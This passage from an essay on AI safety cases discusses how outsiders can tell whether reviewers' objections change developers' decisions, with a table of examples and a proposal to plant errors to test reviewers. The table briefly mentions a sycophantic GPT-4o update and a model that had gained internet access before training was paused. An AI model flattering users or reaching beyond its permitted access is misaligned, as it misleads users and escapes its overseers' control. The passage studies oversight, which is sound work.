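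This benefit depends on people who have the time and expertise to read the case critically. A paid adviser on the Nimrod's case did not read the reports properly. A published case can also reassure people before anyone has checked it, so a developer should state prominently which parts are missing and whether a decision already depends on the case.

### Signs that bad news gets through

Rae and Alexander suggest asking how often safety work leads to significant changes in design or operations. Outsiders can look for such changes without waiting for an accident, and AI companies have provided some examples.

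| Sign | Example | Limits of the example |
|---|---|---|
| The developer withdraws a claim | Anthropic told METR that a certain training pressure had been negligible, then found evidence that it might not have been | The model was already in use |
| A reviewer rejects evidence | METR found Anthropic's survey of 16 staff inadequate | METR still agreed with the conclusion, for other reasons |
| The developer upholds an objection | OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o | It had launched the update despite its testers' unease |
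| The developer delays work | OpenAI paused its frontier training in September 2026 | A model had already gained internet access |

No reviewer of a safety case stopped a release in any of these examples. A stopped release would be the most convincing sign that safety cases have an effect, because a delay costs the company money.

A long run of approvals is a reason for suspicion. If one release in ten had a serious flaw and the review caught every one, the chance of 30 approvals in a row would be about 4%, so after a run that long, either serious flaws are probably rarer or the review is missing some. But a company can make its review look rigorous by withdrawing trivial claims and delaying products that were late anyway, so outsiders should ask what the company gave up with each change and whether the change reduced a risk.

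An organisation that has never received bad news from its reviewers can plant an error in a copy of the case to test whether they would report it. The hospital, for example, could give its outside reviewers a copy in which the pharmacists' report covers the wrong version of the software, and see whether they send it back.
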